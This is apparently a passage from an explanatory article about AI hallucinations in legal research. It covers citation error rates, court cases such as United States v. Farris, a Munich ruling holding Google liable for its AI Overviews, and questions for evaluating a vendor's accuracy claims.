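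Newer models don't always invent fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates include only cases that don't exist and names that don't match the citation, not real cases that fail to support the text.

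The best AI citation checker tested, built on GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors, most of them planted, in a set of 1,300 excerpts. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that about three in five of its flags were false alarms. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to find without a subscription to a commercial database.

### Errors that reached a court

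A hallucination in a court filing is a miss in actual use, because it got past every check the filer made. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026. Vaquill (2026) reported that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 12 October were from the United States. The American share is high partly because American court records are easier to search.

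The count of 2,334 cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. It would be 2.3% of 100,000 filings, but 0.23% of a million. The count also leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The database provides little evidence about specialist legal tools, since most cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

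Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinated filings a major problem. But the count would also fall if the remaining errors were harder to spot, or if judges stopped writing about them.

A case cited in a brief can be real and still be misquoted or misdescribed. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined briefs that a lawyer had drafted with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The judges became suspicious partly because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs cited real authorities, but three of the quotations did not appear in those authorities. The briefs also claimed that the court had reversed a tougher sentence in an earlier case, when the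 court had upheld that sentence.

The lawyer admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him" and cited the Stanford study as a reason to be careful even with tools from trusted providers.

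Dahn considers incorrect references in otherwise correct answers a low risk, because a researcher who reads the source will notice them. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot. Both views depend on how often lawyers read the sources, and the lawyer in *Farris* did not read them carefully enough.

### When the provider is liable

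In *Farris*, the person who used the tool was held responsible for its errors. On 28 May 2026, however, a regional court in Munich ruled that Google, the provider, was directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that a summary had wrongly said a publishing house ran subscription scams.

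According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave three reasons: the summaries used their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a legal remedy. The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google said it would appeal and that the decision was not yet final, Security Management reported.

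The injunction is temporary and rests on German law, so it may not hold elsewhere. But if higher courts accept the reasoning, links to sources will not protect a provider when the sources don't support the text. The provider would then have a financial reason to measure whether its sources support the text, as well as whether they exist.

### Seven questions for a vendor

Most product claims, like Amazon's 99% soundness figure for its formal checker, are hard to interpret without the counts behind them. The questions below cover the information that is usually missing. The second column applies them to a claim by Alexi, one of the companies in the Vals test, that its legal research tool "scored 80% accuracy" against 71% for lawyers.

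| Question | Answer for Alexi's 80% |
|---|---|
| Which unit? | a grade for each response, with partial credit |
| Which reference? | reference answers and expected sources from law firms |
| Which inputs? | single US research questions, with the jurisdiction given and no follow-ups |
| How many cases? | about 200, so roughly 74% to 85% |
| Who labelled them? | at least two lawyers or law librarians per question, who did not know which product they were grading |
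| What share went unanswered? | about 1% |
| What happens after an update? | the score describes the version of July 2025 |

Alexi can answer most of these questions because an outsider ran the test and published its methods. But a buyer still can't tell how many of the imperfect responses contained a false statement and how many only left something out. Alexi would have to publish both numbers to support a claim about hallucinations.

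Alexi also advertises its 99% response rate as an advantage over ChatGPT, which it says failed to respond four times as often. In the eight cases behind that comparison, ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find the right documents, though it often went on to answer from memory. A sound system should report a missing source. A high response rate is an advantage only if the tool had adequate sources for the questions it answered, so a buyer should ask Alexi how many of its answers lacked adequate sources.
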